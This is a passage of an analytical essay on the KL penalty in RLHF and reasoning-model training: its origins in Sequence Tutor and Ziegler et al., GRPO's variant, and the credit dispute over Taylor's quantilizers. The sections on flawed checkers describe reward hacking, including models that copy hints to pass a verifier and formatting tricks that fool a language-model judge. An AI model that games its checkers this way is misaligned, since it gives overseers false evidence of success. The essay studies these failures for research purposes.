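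But Fox and colleagues meant the caution to be temporary. As samples accumulate, the estimates improve, so they steadily weaken the penalty until the agent takes the best action. In RLHF, more reinforcement learning does not correct the reward model, and only more labels or a better model can. If the errors remain, Fox's argument gives a reason to keep the penalty throughout training.

### Staying near a model trained on data

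Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, used a trained sequence model as the fixed reference, as RLHF now does. They trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. It wrote dull melodies and repeated itself, so they improved it with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on rules of music theory. They kept a frozen copy of the original network and maximized

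$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Multiplying by $c$ gives the RLHF objective with $c$ in place of β. They set $c$ to 0.5 because they liked the sound of the results.

They gave two main reasons. First, they wanted a method that did not treat either the reward or the data as a perfect measure of success. Designers often can't fully trust rewards that they write by hand, and they acknowledged that their own music rules were incomplete. The data contained biases, and the model had learned bad habits from it. Earlier projects had also started from a trained model, but reinforcement learning then overwrote what it had learned. The second reason was diversity, since the penalty rewards a policy for keeping its outputs varied.

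In the original network's output, 63 percent of notes were excessively repeated, and the three versions of the method reduced this to nearly zero. In 192 ratings, people found all three more pleasing than the original. A model trained on the rules alone lost what it had learned from the songs. Its average note was about as probable under the original network as a random choice among the 38 possible notes.

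In a second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules as strings of text, the model could exploit the reward by repeating a single nitrogen atom or writing long chains of carbon, so the team patched the reward by hand. With the patched reward and the KL penalty, the share of valid molecules rose from 30 to 36 percent, but a standard measure of how drug-like they were fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The trained model tended to generate simple molecules with a lot of carbon. These scored well on other parts of the reward, and the penalty did little to discourage them because carbon was already very likely under the original model. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher similarly exploited a behavior that scored well and that the penalty did little to discourage.

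Jaques and colleagues distinguish their work from two earlier algorithms it builds on. Ψ-learning uses the previous policy as its reference, which limits how far each update can move the policy, while G-learning uses a uniform prior. Neither had been used to improve a model already trained on data. Of the sources discussed so far, their paper is the earliest to give distrust of the reward itself as a reason for staying close to a trained model.

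### The three purposes in Ziegler's paper

Ziegler and colleagues took the method from Jaques and applied it to GPT-2 with a learned reward. They name three purposes for the KL term. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, it is also part of the task definition, because labelers judged only the style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

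The first purpose follows from splitting the penalty in two:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;=\; \beta\, H(\pi) \;+\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_0(y \mid x)\right]$$

$H(\pi)$ is the entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many outputs. The other term rewards text that has high probability under the reference policy. An entropy bonus has the same effect as a KL penalty toward a uniform distribution, which was Fox's usual choice.

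The unpenalized model wrote its "These These These" gibberish after three different passages of fiction. The team also trained a model with only the entropy bonus, targeting 30 nats over 24 tokens, which is about as much variety as choosing among three or four equally likely tokens at each position. This model wrote more varied gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly". Both models had a mean score of about 8, meaning the classifier gives their text a 99.97 percent probability of being positive. So the entropy bonus can't be what kept the ordinary runs coherent. In contrast, one version of Sequence Tutor kept only the penalty's other term and added randomness when generating, and people liked its melodies about as much as those of the best version with the full penalty.

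The second purpose is closest to Taylor's, but it is doubtful how well the penalty served it at these settings. The cheerful-text model had a KL target of 10 nats, and its reward model was fitted to 5,000 comparisons of four texts each, or 20,000 texts from the original model. A policy that wrote only the kind of text the original model writes once in 22,000 attempts would have a divergence of 10 nats, and the reward model's training data would have included about one example of such text. Training still worked, and collecting new labels from the policy as it changed gave no improvement on the style tasks, so the reward model must have generalized well to kinds of text that were rare in its training data.

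For summaries, the penalty wasn't enough on its own. Both versions of the summarizer had it, but labelers preferred the one trained with ongoing labels 64 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 65 percent on news. (The paper's introduction gives 71 percent for Reddit posts.) Ongoing labels serve the second purpose differently, by shifting the range where the reward model is valid as the policy changes.

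The controller that adjusted β had a more practical purpose, which was to make runs with different random seeds comparable. With $\mathrm{KL}_t$ for the current divergence and $\mathrm{KL}^*$ for the target, the rule was

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}^*}{\mathrm{KL}^*},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

If the target is 10 nats and the policy's KL is 10.5, β rises by 0.5 percent per update. At 12 nats or more, it rises by 2 percent per update, so doubling β takes 35 updates. β therefore changes little if the KL exceeds the target briefly, but it keeps rising for as long as the KL stays above the target.

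In *Lecture 10* of his RLHF course, Lambert compares Ziegler's method with the early version of PPO, which doubled or halved its coefficient to keep the size of each step near a target. Ziegler's target was for the total distance from the original model. Lambert reports that developers who keep the penalty have since gone back to a small fixed β. This change gave up a direct limit on divergence, the quantity used in the formal comparison with quantilizers.

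### What later papers kept

Stiennon and colleagues, who trained summarizers at OpenAI in 2020, kept two of the three purposes. They wanted the penalty to prevent the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs, and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model had seen in training. They no longer needed the third purpose, because their labelers judged whole summaries and the reference policy had already learned to summarize.

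Of Ziegler's three reasons for the KL penalty, the 2022 InstructGPT paper kept only the one closest to mild optimization, which was to reduce over-optimization of the reward model. The penalty itself hardly changed.

RLHF also made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tasks, and the KL penalty didn't solve this problem. The developers mixed ordinary next-word training into the reinforcement learning, as Lambert quotes them, "to fix the performance regressions on public NLP datasets". A larger KL coefficient had lowered the reward and still not fully restored performance. One likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on the prompts used in training, so abilities that those prompts don't exercise can decay without increasing the penalty.

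### A principled guard or a stopgap?

Korbak and colleagues also made their Bayesian argument in a forum post, where they claim that the KL penalty is principled and not a hack. The comments on the post contain the clearest dispute about what the penalty is for.

One commenter thought that training should usually converge on a single best output, because the best action isn't random, and that anyone who wants ten different drafts should put variety into the reward. They saw staying close to web text as a shortcut to use until people can describe what they really want and optimize that. They still thought the KL term was useful for keeping the model exploring and for making it change slowly enough that the reward model, and perhaps the human overseer, could keep up. A step limit with regular new labels would serve that second purpose at least as well as a fixed reference. Another commenter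 thought a well-tuned PPO could do without the penalty because its own step limit controls the rate of change, but claimed this only for training that changes the policy a little.

A second commenter disagreed and thought it very important that RLHF produce a conditional version of the original model. The first commenter seems to assume that people will eventually give good feedback even on tasks as hard as telling the truth. If they never do, staying close to existing data is important protection against optimizing for bad feedback. For a model meant to predict the world, the goal is to stay close to the data, and the feedback only selects which part of the distribution to use.

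The two sides agree that some restraint helps while feedback is imperfect, but they disagree about whether feedback will become good enough to make restraint unnecessary. The reply also assumes that the penalty is an effective guard, which depends on β. A conditional version of the original model can still be far from ordinary behavior if the condition is rare enough. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty gave no better gold scores than early stopping. So the argument from bad feedback supports a tight penalty much more than it supports the loose ones developers have often used.

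In his replies, Korbak attributed the disagreement to different views of what a language model should be. Closeness to human knowledge and reasoning may be valuable in itself if people want a source of knowledge to question, but closeness to the original distribution may have only instrumental value if they want a decision-maker and the text was only a way to train it. He was responding to a commenter who had pointed out that models were going to search the web and talk to people, where choosing good actions matters more than matching a distribution. For such a model, almost the only reason to stay close to the original distribution is that the feedback may be unreliable.

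## Why did many reasoning-model recipes drop the penalty?

Developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, replaced the reward model with automatic checkers and then often removed the KL penalty. This change helps test what the penalty was for. If it was mainly meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, developers had little reason to keep it. But automatic checkers make mistakes too, so the reason remained if the penalty was a precaution against optimizing any flawed score too hard.

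### What a checker changes

In RLVR, a program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs its code against tests. *DAPO* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. A reward model becomes less reliable as outputs stop resembling its training data, but a program that compares two numbers has no training data, so it works just as well on text the reference policy would never write.

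The penalty also limits how well a model can learn to solve hard problems. With a reward of 1 for passing, 0 for failing and β = 0.1, the best penalized policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of passing by about 22,000. If the reference policy solves a problem less than once in 22,000 attempts, the best penalized policy still fails it more than half the time. Mild optimization is meant to impose this kind of limit, but developers of reasoning models most want their models to solve problems beyond the reference policy's ability.

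Long reasoning makes the conflict worse because training tends to change a network's habits everywhere, so the divergence grows with each token. Suppose a model learns to stop and check its work, and a word like "wait" makes up one token in 100 instead of the reference policy's one in 10,000. That adds 0.036 nats per token, or 181 nats over a 5,000-token solution. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 18 points, while passing earns only 1. Length wouldn't matter if the policy kept only the reference policy's correct solutions, because the divergence would then be the same however long they were.

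### Recipes without the penalty, and some that kept it

The DAPO team left out the KL term, arguing that a model's distribution can move far from where it started while it learns long reasoning, so the restriction "is not necessary." But a large divergence shows only that the penalty would get in the way. Concluding that the penalty is unnecessary also requires trusting the reward. The team addresses this separately, noting that reward models are prone to reward hacking and that they score the accuracy of final answers instead.

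The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) includes a direct test of the penalty. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL coefficient of 0.001, then continued from that checkpoint in a second stage. When they kept the penalty on in the second stage, the policy moved rapidly back toward the reference, and its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, stopped improving. The reference policy was already a reasoning model, so the need to learn long reasoning from scratch can't be the whole explanation.

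*Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports a much weaker effect. Without the penalty, ordinary training raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five sets of math problems from 41.5 to 54.0 percent. Adding the penalty changed accuracy only slightly, and whether it helped or hurt depended on which reward the team used. They infer that the model stayed fairly close to its starting point even without the penalty, but similar accuracy doesn't show that, because two models can solve the same problems by writing very different text.

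According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models also dropped the KL penalty in 2025, while a Kimi team kept it for training stability. Lambert reports in his lecture on regularization that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy, and that the GLM-5 team removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement." He also reports that when his own group trained TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero.

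Not every recipe dropped the penalty. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) keeps it to limit drift and to stabilize training on the small datasets typical of verifiable tasks. It also allows the reference to be a moving average of the policy, which would follow the policy instead of anchoring it. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) still describes the penalty as a common addition to RLVR.

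The stated reasons for dropping the penalty are speed, scores and stable training. They don't show whether any laboratory's 2026 safety documents name distance from a reference policy as a safeguard.

### GRPO's penalty was already a different one

Many reasoning recipes build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several outputs for each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. GRPO originally included a KL penalty, but *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) shows that this penalty doesn't affect the policy the way the RLHF penalty does.

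During training, the penalty pushes an output's probability down when the new policy favors it more than the reference policy does, and up when the new policy favors it less. The strength of the push depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. It is the log of the ratio for the RLHF penalty, and 1 minus the inverse of the ratio for GRPO's. If an output has become 100 times more probable, the RLHF penalty pushes its probability down with a strength of 4.6 and GRPO's with a strength of 0.99, and GRPO's downward push never exceeds 1. If an output has become 100 times less probable, the values are −4.6 and −99, where the minus sign means an upward push.

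Liu and colleagues call GRPO's version a biased approximation, accurate only while the two policies are close. A short calculation shows what it approximates. The average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over a policy's own outputs is zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)\nabla \log \pi(y)\right] \;=\; -\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) \;=\; \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

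On average, then, GRPO penalizes KL divergence in TRPO's direction, which guards less well against rare exploits. The best policy under this penalty gives each output a likelihood ratio of $\beta/(\lambda - r)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. The table compares the two penalties at β = 0.1 for a reward of 1 or 0, treating each answer as a single choice.

| Reference policy's chance of passing | Best policy's chance, RLHF penalty | Best policy's chance, GRPO penalty |
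|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.02% | 90% |

Under the RLHF penalty, a way of passing that was rare before training stays rare. Under GRPO's penalty, the best policy passes about 90 percent of the time, whether passing was common or extremely rare before training. The same is true when passing means using a rare trick that fools the checker. The table describes what each penalty favors, not what a run would produce, because real training would seldom discover a one-in-a-million output and GRPO applies its penalty token by token. But developers who removed GRPO's penalty gave up much less of a quantilizer's protection than one might expect from the name it shares with the RLHF penalty. The Skywork test also used the GRPO form, so it is evidence about that form.

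In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter math model and β = 0.5, both forms of the penalty led to lower reward than training without it, and the RLHF form kept the policy closer to the reference. Liu and colleagues also tested a plausible implementation that differentiates the average log-ratio directly. The gradient of that term averages to zero, and the run was nearly identical to one with no penalty.

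### Relaxing the penalty where the reference is unsure

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, suggest keeping the penalty but relaxing it where a model has to learn something new. They trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to $N$ digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add longer numbers. Most steps needed no change, but success depended on a few "critical tokens" where the model tended to treat the number as shorter than it was. One such mistake always made the answer wrong, and the original model was much less certain at these tokens than elsewhere.

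Their penalty multiplies each token's log-ratio by a measure of the reference policy's certainty:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[J^{k}\,\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right], \qquad J = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the reference policy's distribution over the next token, and $H_{\max}$ is its maximum possible value. $J$ is 1 when the reference policy is certain and 0 when it considers every token equally likely. A larger exponent $k$ makes the penalty fall more sharply as certainty drops from 1. With $k = 10$, 90 percent of the penalty remains at a certainty of 0.99, and 0.6 percent remains at a certainty of 0.6.

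A model trained on numbers of up to seven digits learned eight-digit addition much better with this penalty than with the standard one. Under the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens kept falling back to its starting value. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from one small model on one simple task.

Relaxing the penalty where the reference policy is uncertain is sensible for exploration. As a safety measure, it is roughly the reverse of the pessimistic imitator that Cohen and colleagues propose, which becomes more cautious and asks for help where its models of the demonstrators disagree. The two methods respond to different kinds of uncertainty, since a policy can be spread over many tokens simply because people would write many different things there. As Vassoyan and colleagues note, their measure leaves out uncertainty about the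 model itself, and the full penalty still applies where the reference policy is confidently wrong.

### From the reference to the sampler

Lambert contrasts RLHF, which still uses a small fixed β (such as 0.05 in the open training codebase open-instruct), with the many reasoning recipes that had no KL term. He shows a run of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with β = 0, in which the reward climbed over about a million attempts while the divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated. He considers this healthy. The run started from a base model without supervised fine-tuning, so no one had trained its reference policy to behave well.

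Regularization has come back in a different form with tool use. Developers usually generate an agent's training text with a separate copy of the model, which can be several updates old or compute slightly different probabilities. The training algorithm treats the text as if the current model had written it. An agent's work may take 20 or more turns, and small mismatches can add up until training collapses. In TMax, instability grew beyond ten turns and didn't appear below five.

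The newer methods therefore limit drift from the distribution that generated the samples. One of them, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization, ignores a token during the update when the difference between its probabilities under the generating copy and the current model is too large. This difference is the token's contribution to total variation. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, the ratio is 100 but the difference is only 0.0001, so the token stays in the update. Using the difference avoids the unstable ratios that rare tokens produce, but it would guard poorly against rare exploits, whose probabilities can grow by a large factor while the difference stays tiny.

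Like TRPO's step limit, these methods keep the training estimates valid but don't restrict how far the model ends up from where it began.

Lambert gives another reason why developers can manage without the penalty. A policy that learns from its own samples tends to find high-scoring solutions close to where it started. He cites work showing that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning at the same performance on a new task, and that forgetting tracks KL divergence closely. This weakens the case for using the penalty to preserve old abilities. It is less reassuring about exploits, because a cheat that the model already tries occasionally is also close to where it started.

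### Checkers are flawed too

Lambert's main explanation is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. That is plausible for a math problem with one numerical answer, but a test suite may miss cases, and a program that checks only the final answer doesn't check how the model reached it. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study what happens when a checker accepts some wrong answers, which they call hacks.

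In their main experiment with a language model, the model had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint passed. They first fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent hacks and 40 percent failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4 percent of its answers to new prompts passed, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

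A hack that passes the grader earns the same reward as a correct answer, so the details of training determine which becomes more common. In the simplest model, with one correct answer and one hack, whichever is already more common gains probability relative to the other.

With a KL penalty, the best policy would keep the reference policy's ratio of hacks to correct answers, because exponential tilting boosts every passing answer by the same factor. If the starting model matched the 30/30/40 mixture, about half of the best policy's answers would be correct, compared with the 2.2 percent that GRPO produced. But the penalty pulls only weakly toward that ratio. Going from an even split to nearly all hacks adds about 0.55 nats of KL, or a penalty of 0.055 points at β = 0.1, and an actual run might not reach the optimum.

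Keeping the ratio of cheating to success helps only if the reference policy cheats less often than it succeeds. Suppose the reference policy succeeds half the time on an easy problem and cheats once in 1,000 attempts. A penalized policy that always passes would cheat about 0.2 percent of the time. On a hard problem, the reference policy might succeed once in 10,000 attempts and cheat once in 100. The best policy at β = 0.1 would cheat 98.6 percent of the time, while a 0.1-quantilizer would cheat 10 percent of the time and mostly fail. Reasoning models increasingly train on problems like the second, which their reference policies can seldom solve.

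Because the reward is bounded, so is the divergence, and Moya and colleagues use this to bound how much the chance of a hack can change. If training starts at the reference policy, where a fraction $p$ of answers pass, the divergence can't exceed $(1-p)/\beta$, and the chance of a hack can't change by more than the square root of half the divergence. When 60 percent of answers pass at the start and β = 0.1, the divergence can be up to 4 nats, and the bound on the change in the chance of a hack is 1.41, which rules out nothing because a probability can't change by more than 1. For this bound to guarantee that hacks rise by at most 10 percentage points, β would have to be at least 20.

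They also prove, more generally, that no method that relies only on the policy and the checker, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. Two worlds could share a checker while the correct answers in one are the hacks in the other. Training would produce the same record in both, so an update that reduces hacks in one would reduce correct answers in the other. A quantilizer can't guarantee fewer hacks without this loss either, because its cap only limits how much more common a hack can become.

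Their own remedy adds information by auditing accepted answers to see whether they are really correct. It lowers the probability of audited hacks, but removes the part of that update that would slow the rise in passing answers. In the digit task, this raised correctness to 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted answer and to 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter.

### Did removing the penalty make exploitation worse?

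The closest test comes from Ackermann and colleagues, who trained small models with and without a KL penalty on three kinds of reward. Two scored answers to grade-school math problems, one using a rule and the other using the language-model judge described earlier. The third was a learned reward model for general instructions, for which the table shows how often a stronger model preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers.

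| Reward | Model size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Learned reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
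| Learned reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

With the rule, the penalty did nothing useful and held the smaller model back, which supports the developers' decision to drop it. With the judge, the larger model ended up far worse than it started when trained without a penalty. The tricks that fooled the judge included extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The difference for the smaller model is within the variation between runs.

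With the learned reward model, the penalty helped at every model size, even though the team stopped each run early based on its training score. This counts somewhat against Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty does no more than early stopping. However, the stopping rule may not have picked the best moment for the unpenalized runs, and the team tuned the penalty's strength separately for each model size.

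Removing the penalty made exploitation worse when the reward was easy to game, at least in small models. The rule for math answers was hard to game, so the experiment doesn't cover the most important case for deployed systems, a large reasoning model or coding agent trained on tests it can game. I found no comparison of such a system with and without the penalty. Reports of models gaming their checkers can't isolate the penalty's effect, because recipes that drop it usually also change the reward, the length of the reasoning and the amount of training.

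## Is this a case of an idea adopted without credit?

The historical claim is that RLHF's developers took the idea behind the quantilizer from Jessica Taylor without crediting her. This requires that her idea came first, that the developers knew about it, that their case for the penalty repeated something distinctive in hers, and that they didn't cite her. Ziegler and colleagues didn't cite her, but the rest of the claim holds only in part.

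Using someone's work without credit is a serious fault, and showing that it happened takes evidence of influence as well as a missing citation. A missing citation alone may only mean that someone overlooked a related paper, which is a small fault that everyone commits in a fast-moving field.

### Who came first?

Taylor posted her definition of the quantilizer, with the proof that it is optimal, on 28 September 2015, according to LessWrong's index of posts. MIRI announced her paper two months later. Control theorists had been penalizing KL divergence from a reference since 2006, so RLHF's formula can't have originated with her. She has a stronger claim to the reason for using it, because her post came about a year before Jaques and colleagues, whose method Ziegler's team adopted, gave distrust of the reward as a reason to stay near a trained model.

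Taylor started from two earlier ideas outside control theory and presented her result as a new way to state them. One was about learning a concept from positive examples alone, and the other was about an AI that acts as the best human adviser. She hoped the same constraint would lead to cautious classifiers. For example, an AI that had learned to tell smiling people from frowning people should decline to classify a smiley face made of molecules. She was asking what a system should do with unfamiliar cases, while the control theorists had asked how to steer a system with little effort.

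The safety literature did contain RLHF's objective, though. A forum post called *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, probably Taylor's and probably from 2016, considers an agent that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \;-\; \lambda\, D_a(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At infinite order the best policy is a quantilizer. At order 1 this is the penalized objective of RLHF, with $\lambda$ in place of β. The post includes versions that one could train from samples, and it credits a colleague named Patrick with the suggestion that the base distribution could be a learned model of what a person would do. Apart from the learned reward, that is close to the recipe that Ziegler and colleagues followed in 2019.

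The post also warns that at lower orders, the agent may make some actions much more probable than the base distribution does, which a quantilizer never does. In its example, a person and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but in different ways. An AI that imitates the person's way usually fails, so a quantilizer built on that imitation also fails unless $q$ is very small. With a lower-order penalty, the AI can solve the puzzle, but there is little guarantee that it does so as a person would. Anyone who took the KL penalty from this post would have seen the warning, so its absence from a paper on RLHF would be slight evidence against borrowing.

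### What the developers knew

In MIRI's 2016 research agenda, Taylor and colleagues thank two of Ziegler's co-authors, Paul Christiano and, to a lesser extent, Dario Amodei, for seeding many of the agenda's initial ideas. This is better evidence that Christiano influenced MIRI than that MIRI influenced him. They say he strongly influenced the topics of robust human imitation and informed oversight, which means helping a supervisor judge what a system has done, but they don't specifically link him to mild optimization.

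Both teams also thank Jan Leike, another safety researcher, for conversations or comments. Contact is easy to show in a field this small, so it is weak evidence about where a formula came from.

A comment under Taylor's September 2015 post is more specific. The commenter objected that there seemed to be no practical way to sample from a quantilizer in general, or to train one, because Taylor's constraint covers every possible cost function and nobody can optimize against all of them. He proposed considering only the cost functions that a learning system could represent, and training the cost function and the quantilizer against each other by gradient descent. He thought the result looked much closer to what people already did in practice, and like a sensible adjustment to apprenticeship learning, in which a system learns a task from an expert's behavior.

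The commenter was almost certainly Christiano. The reply to him mentions "your post on mimicry", and Taylor and colleagues list *Mimicry and meeting halfway* as a post Christiano published on 19 September 2015, nine days before Taylor's. It proposes that a person do a task in a way designed to be easy for an AI to imitate, so that the AI can find a method within its abilities without doing anything the person would reject. The post on Rényi divergence suggests the same remedy for the Sudoku problem. So Christiano knew about quantilizers in the month Taylor introduced them, and he was thinking about how to train one.

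Christiano also compared the KL penalty to a quantilizer himself. In *Against mimicry*, he called maximization a sensible fallback when a system can't imitate people exactly, but he wanted to avoid some of its problems. A later forum discussion of the essay turned to the danger that reinforcement learning would find and exploit a weakness in the overseer, the person or system that scores the agent. One commenter suggested "something like quantilizing", which he explained as a KL constraint to keep the policy from drifting too far from an attempted imitation. He also explained what motivated the essay and described his own plans for the problem, so this comment too is almost certainly Christiano's.

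This comment is the best evidence for the historical claim. In it, a co-author of the 2019 paper said the KL constraint served the same purpose as a quantilizer, to stop an optimizer from exploiting errors in its score. If he wrote the comment before the paper appeared, he had the comparison in mind while the team was working. If he wrote it afterward, it may only be hindsight. Either way, it doesn't establish where the formula came from, because someone who took the penalty from Jaques and colleagues could notice the resemblance at any time. Posting the comparison on a public forum would also be odd if he were hiding that he had borrowed the idea.

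Christiano didn't think this restraint would be enough. He called it tricky but maybe helpful, and said the weaknesses needed fixing anyway, because a competitive AI would have to search through many possible actions for the one with the highest estimated quality, and that search would find the same weaknesses after training. He mostly hoped to make the overseer itself harder to exploit. The other participant thought the overseer's own search would be safer than reinforcement learning, because the overseer knows the situation and can adapt its search to it, while designers have to set the restrictions on training in advance. Christiano seems to have seen quantilizers as one partial remedy among several, which may help explain why the 2019 paper doesn't discuss them.

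### Did Taylor's argument come along?

Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty, and one of them, keeping the policy where the reward model is valid, resembles Taylor's. But they could have reached this reason without her work. It is well known that models predict badly on data unlike their training data, and their paper describes the problem as distributional shift.

The evidence of borrowing would be stronger if Ziegler and colleagues had used an idea that only the quantilizer literature contained, such as a cap on each output's likelihood ratio or a bound on harm that the score doesn't measure. Their account of the penalty has neither, and it doesn't warn that some outputs could become far more probable even when the average divergence is small. They describe a trade-off between higher reward and less natural text, and say in their conclusion that the penalty is there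 to keep the policy from moving too far from natural language.

Developers could easily have tried a cap, because the KL penalty already requires the log-ratio of every sampled output. They could have subtracted a large amount from the reward of any output whose ratio was above a limit. This wouldn't be a perfect quantilizer, because the cap would only apply to outputs sampled in training. Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 1,024 outputs in the style tasks, and an output that the policy produces once in 10,000 attempts would appear in about one batch in ten. Still, it would be a natural experiment for a team that had started from Taylor's theorem.

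The word "conservative" could mislead a reader who is looking for a connection. Taylor called her condition a conservative cost constraint, and the published version of *Sequence Tutor* has the subtitle "Conservative fine-tuning of sequence generation models with KL-control". But the paper's idea came from control theory, as the term "KL-control" indicates.

### What the references show

Ziegler and colleagues (2019) credit two papers by Jaques and others as the source of their KL penalty. One is *Sequence Tutor*, and the other, also from 2019, applies a similar method to dialogue, learning from people's implicit preferences.

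Ziegler and colleagues cite other safety research but not Taylor. To explain why learning from human preferences in natural language matters for safety, they cite work on amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling, which are proposals for supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge. A sentence on quantilizers would have fit, and given what Christiano knew, leaving it out was a lapse in describing related work.

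But the same list also leaves out Todorov and Kappen, the founders of KL control. Their influence on the penalty is much easier to trace than Taylor's, since the title of the cited paper includes the name of their method. A name's absence from this list is therefore poor evidence about influence, because it is just as consistent with the team being influenced through another paper as with no influence.

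Writers who study the limits of the penalty are more likely to mention quantilizers than those who use it. Cohen and colleagues name quantilization as closely related work, and Kolb counts RLHF's objective as soft optimization. These writers study the restraint itself, while Ziegler's team used it as one part of a training method.

### What counted as mild optimization in 2016

Taylor and colleagues don't claim that restraining an optimizer is a new idea. They call regularization conceptually relevant to mild optimization and cite a 2009 method that regularizes an agent's value estimates. The agent then learns less extreme policies, which are more likely to work in new situations. Taylor and colleagues also describe early stopping as "an example of ad-hoc mild optimization" and mention computer games, where designers limit how far ahead an AI player can search because a player that always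 wins is no fun to play against.

They then write that, to their knowledge, no one had yet tried to regularize against excessive optimization. Read broadly, this was wrong, since KL control already existed. But they had in mind a penalty on how hard a system optimizes, and they suggest penalizing displays of high intelligence. They say it isn't clear how to regularize in this way, because it isn't clear how to measure optimization. A KL penalty is different because it measures how unusual the output is, not how hard the system searched for it.

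Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted much like early stopping in their experiments. If that is right, the penalty belongs with the ad hoc methods that the 2016 agenda by Taylor and her colleagues treats as existing practice, and nobody owed Taylor a citation for using those. Her own contribution was the theorem, which the KL penalty doesn't satisfy.

### Multiple discovery or a forgotten source?

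The sociologist Robert K. Merton studied how scientists assign credit, and two of his ideas could apply here. In the early 1960s he argued that it is normal for several people to make the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, because when a field has the right tools and a pressing problem, more than one person is likely to find the solution.

Merton's other idea is obliteration by incorporation. A discovery can become so familiar that people use it without citing anyone, and eventually most of them don't know who made it. This happened to his own phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". In such cases, losing the citation is a sign of success, because nobody needs to be told where the idea came from.

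Obliteration by incorporation doesn't fit the quantilizer, because the idea never became common knowledge among the people who built RLHF. The LessWrong index lists only six posts on quantilization from 2015 through 2019, and people who discuss the idea still use the name Taylor gave it. The concept fits KL control better. The KL control formula is now a standard part of training language models, and many people who use it have probably never heard of Todorov.

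This is closer to multiple discovery than to adoption without credit, although the discoveries weren't fully independent, because Christiano knew about quantilizers, and they weren't identical. Taylor, and Jaques and colleagues, both concluded that an optimizer with a doubtful score should stay near a trusted distribution, but Taylor proved a bound on harm for one particular way of doing so. The historical claim is mostly about their shared aim.

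### How the guarantee gets lost

The 2015 comment also shows how someone could start from a quantilizer and end up with RLHF's formula. Taylor's constraint is a game between the agent and an adversary who assigns a cost $c$ to each output:

$$\max_\pi \, \min_{c \ge 0} \;\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \;+\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

The adversary's payoff is the average cost under the agent's policy minus $1/q$ times the average cost under the base distribution. This payoff is unbounded if any likelihood ratio exceeds $1/q$, so the agent's best policy is a quantilizer. The commenter proposed using a trained network as the adversary, which would weaken the guarantee to cover only the harms that the network can recognize.

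By the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, the KL penalty is a similar game with a different price:

$$\max_\pi \, \min_{c} \;\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \;-\; \beta\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \;-\; \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{c}\right]\right)$$

Here the adversary's best choice of cost is the log of the likelihood ratio. A language model gives the probability of any text it writes, so developers can compute this cost directly, without training an adversary.

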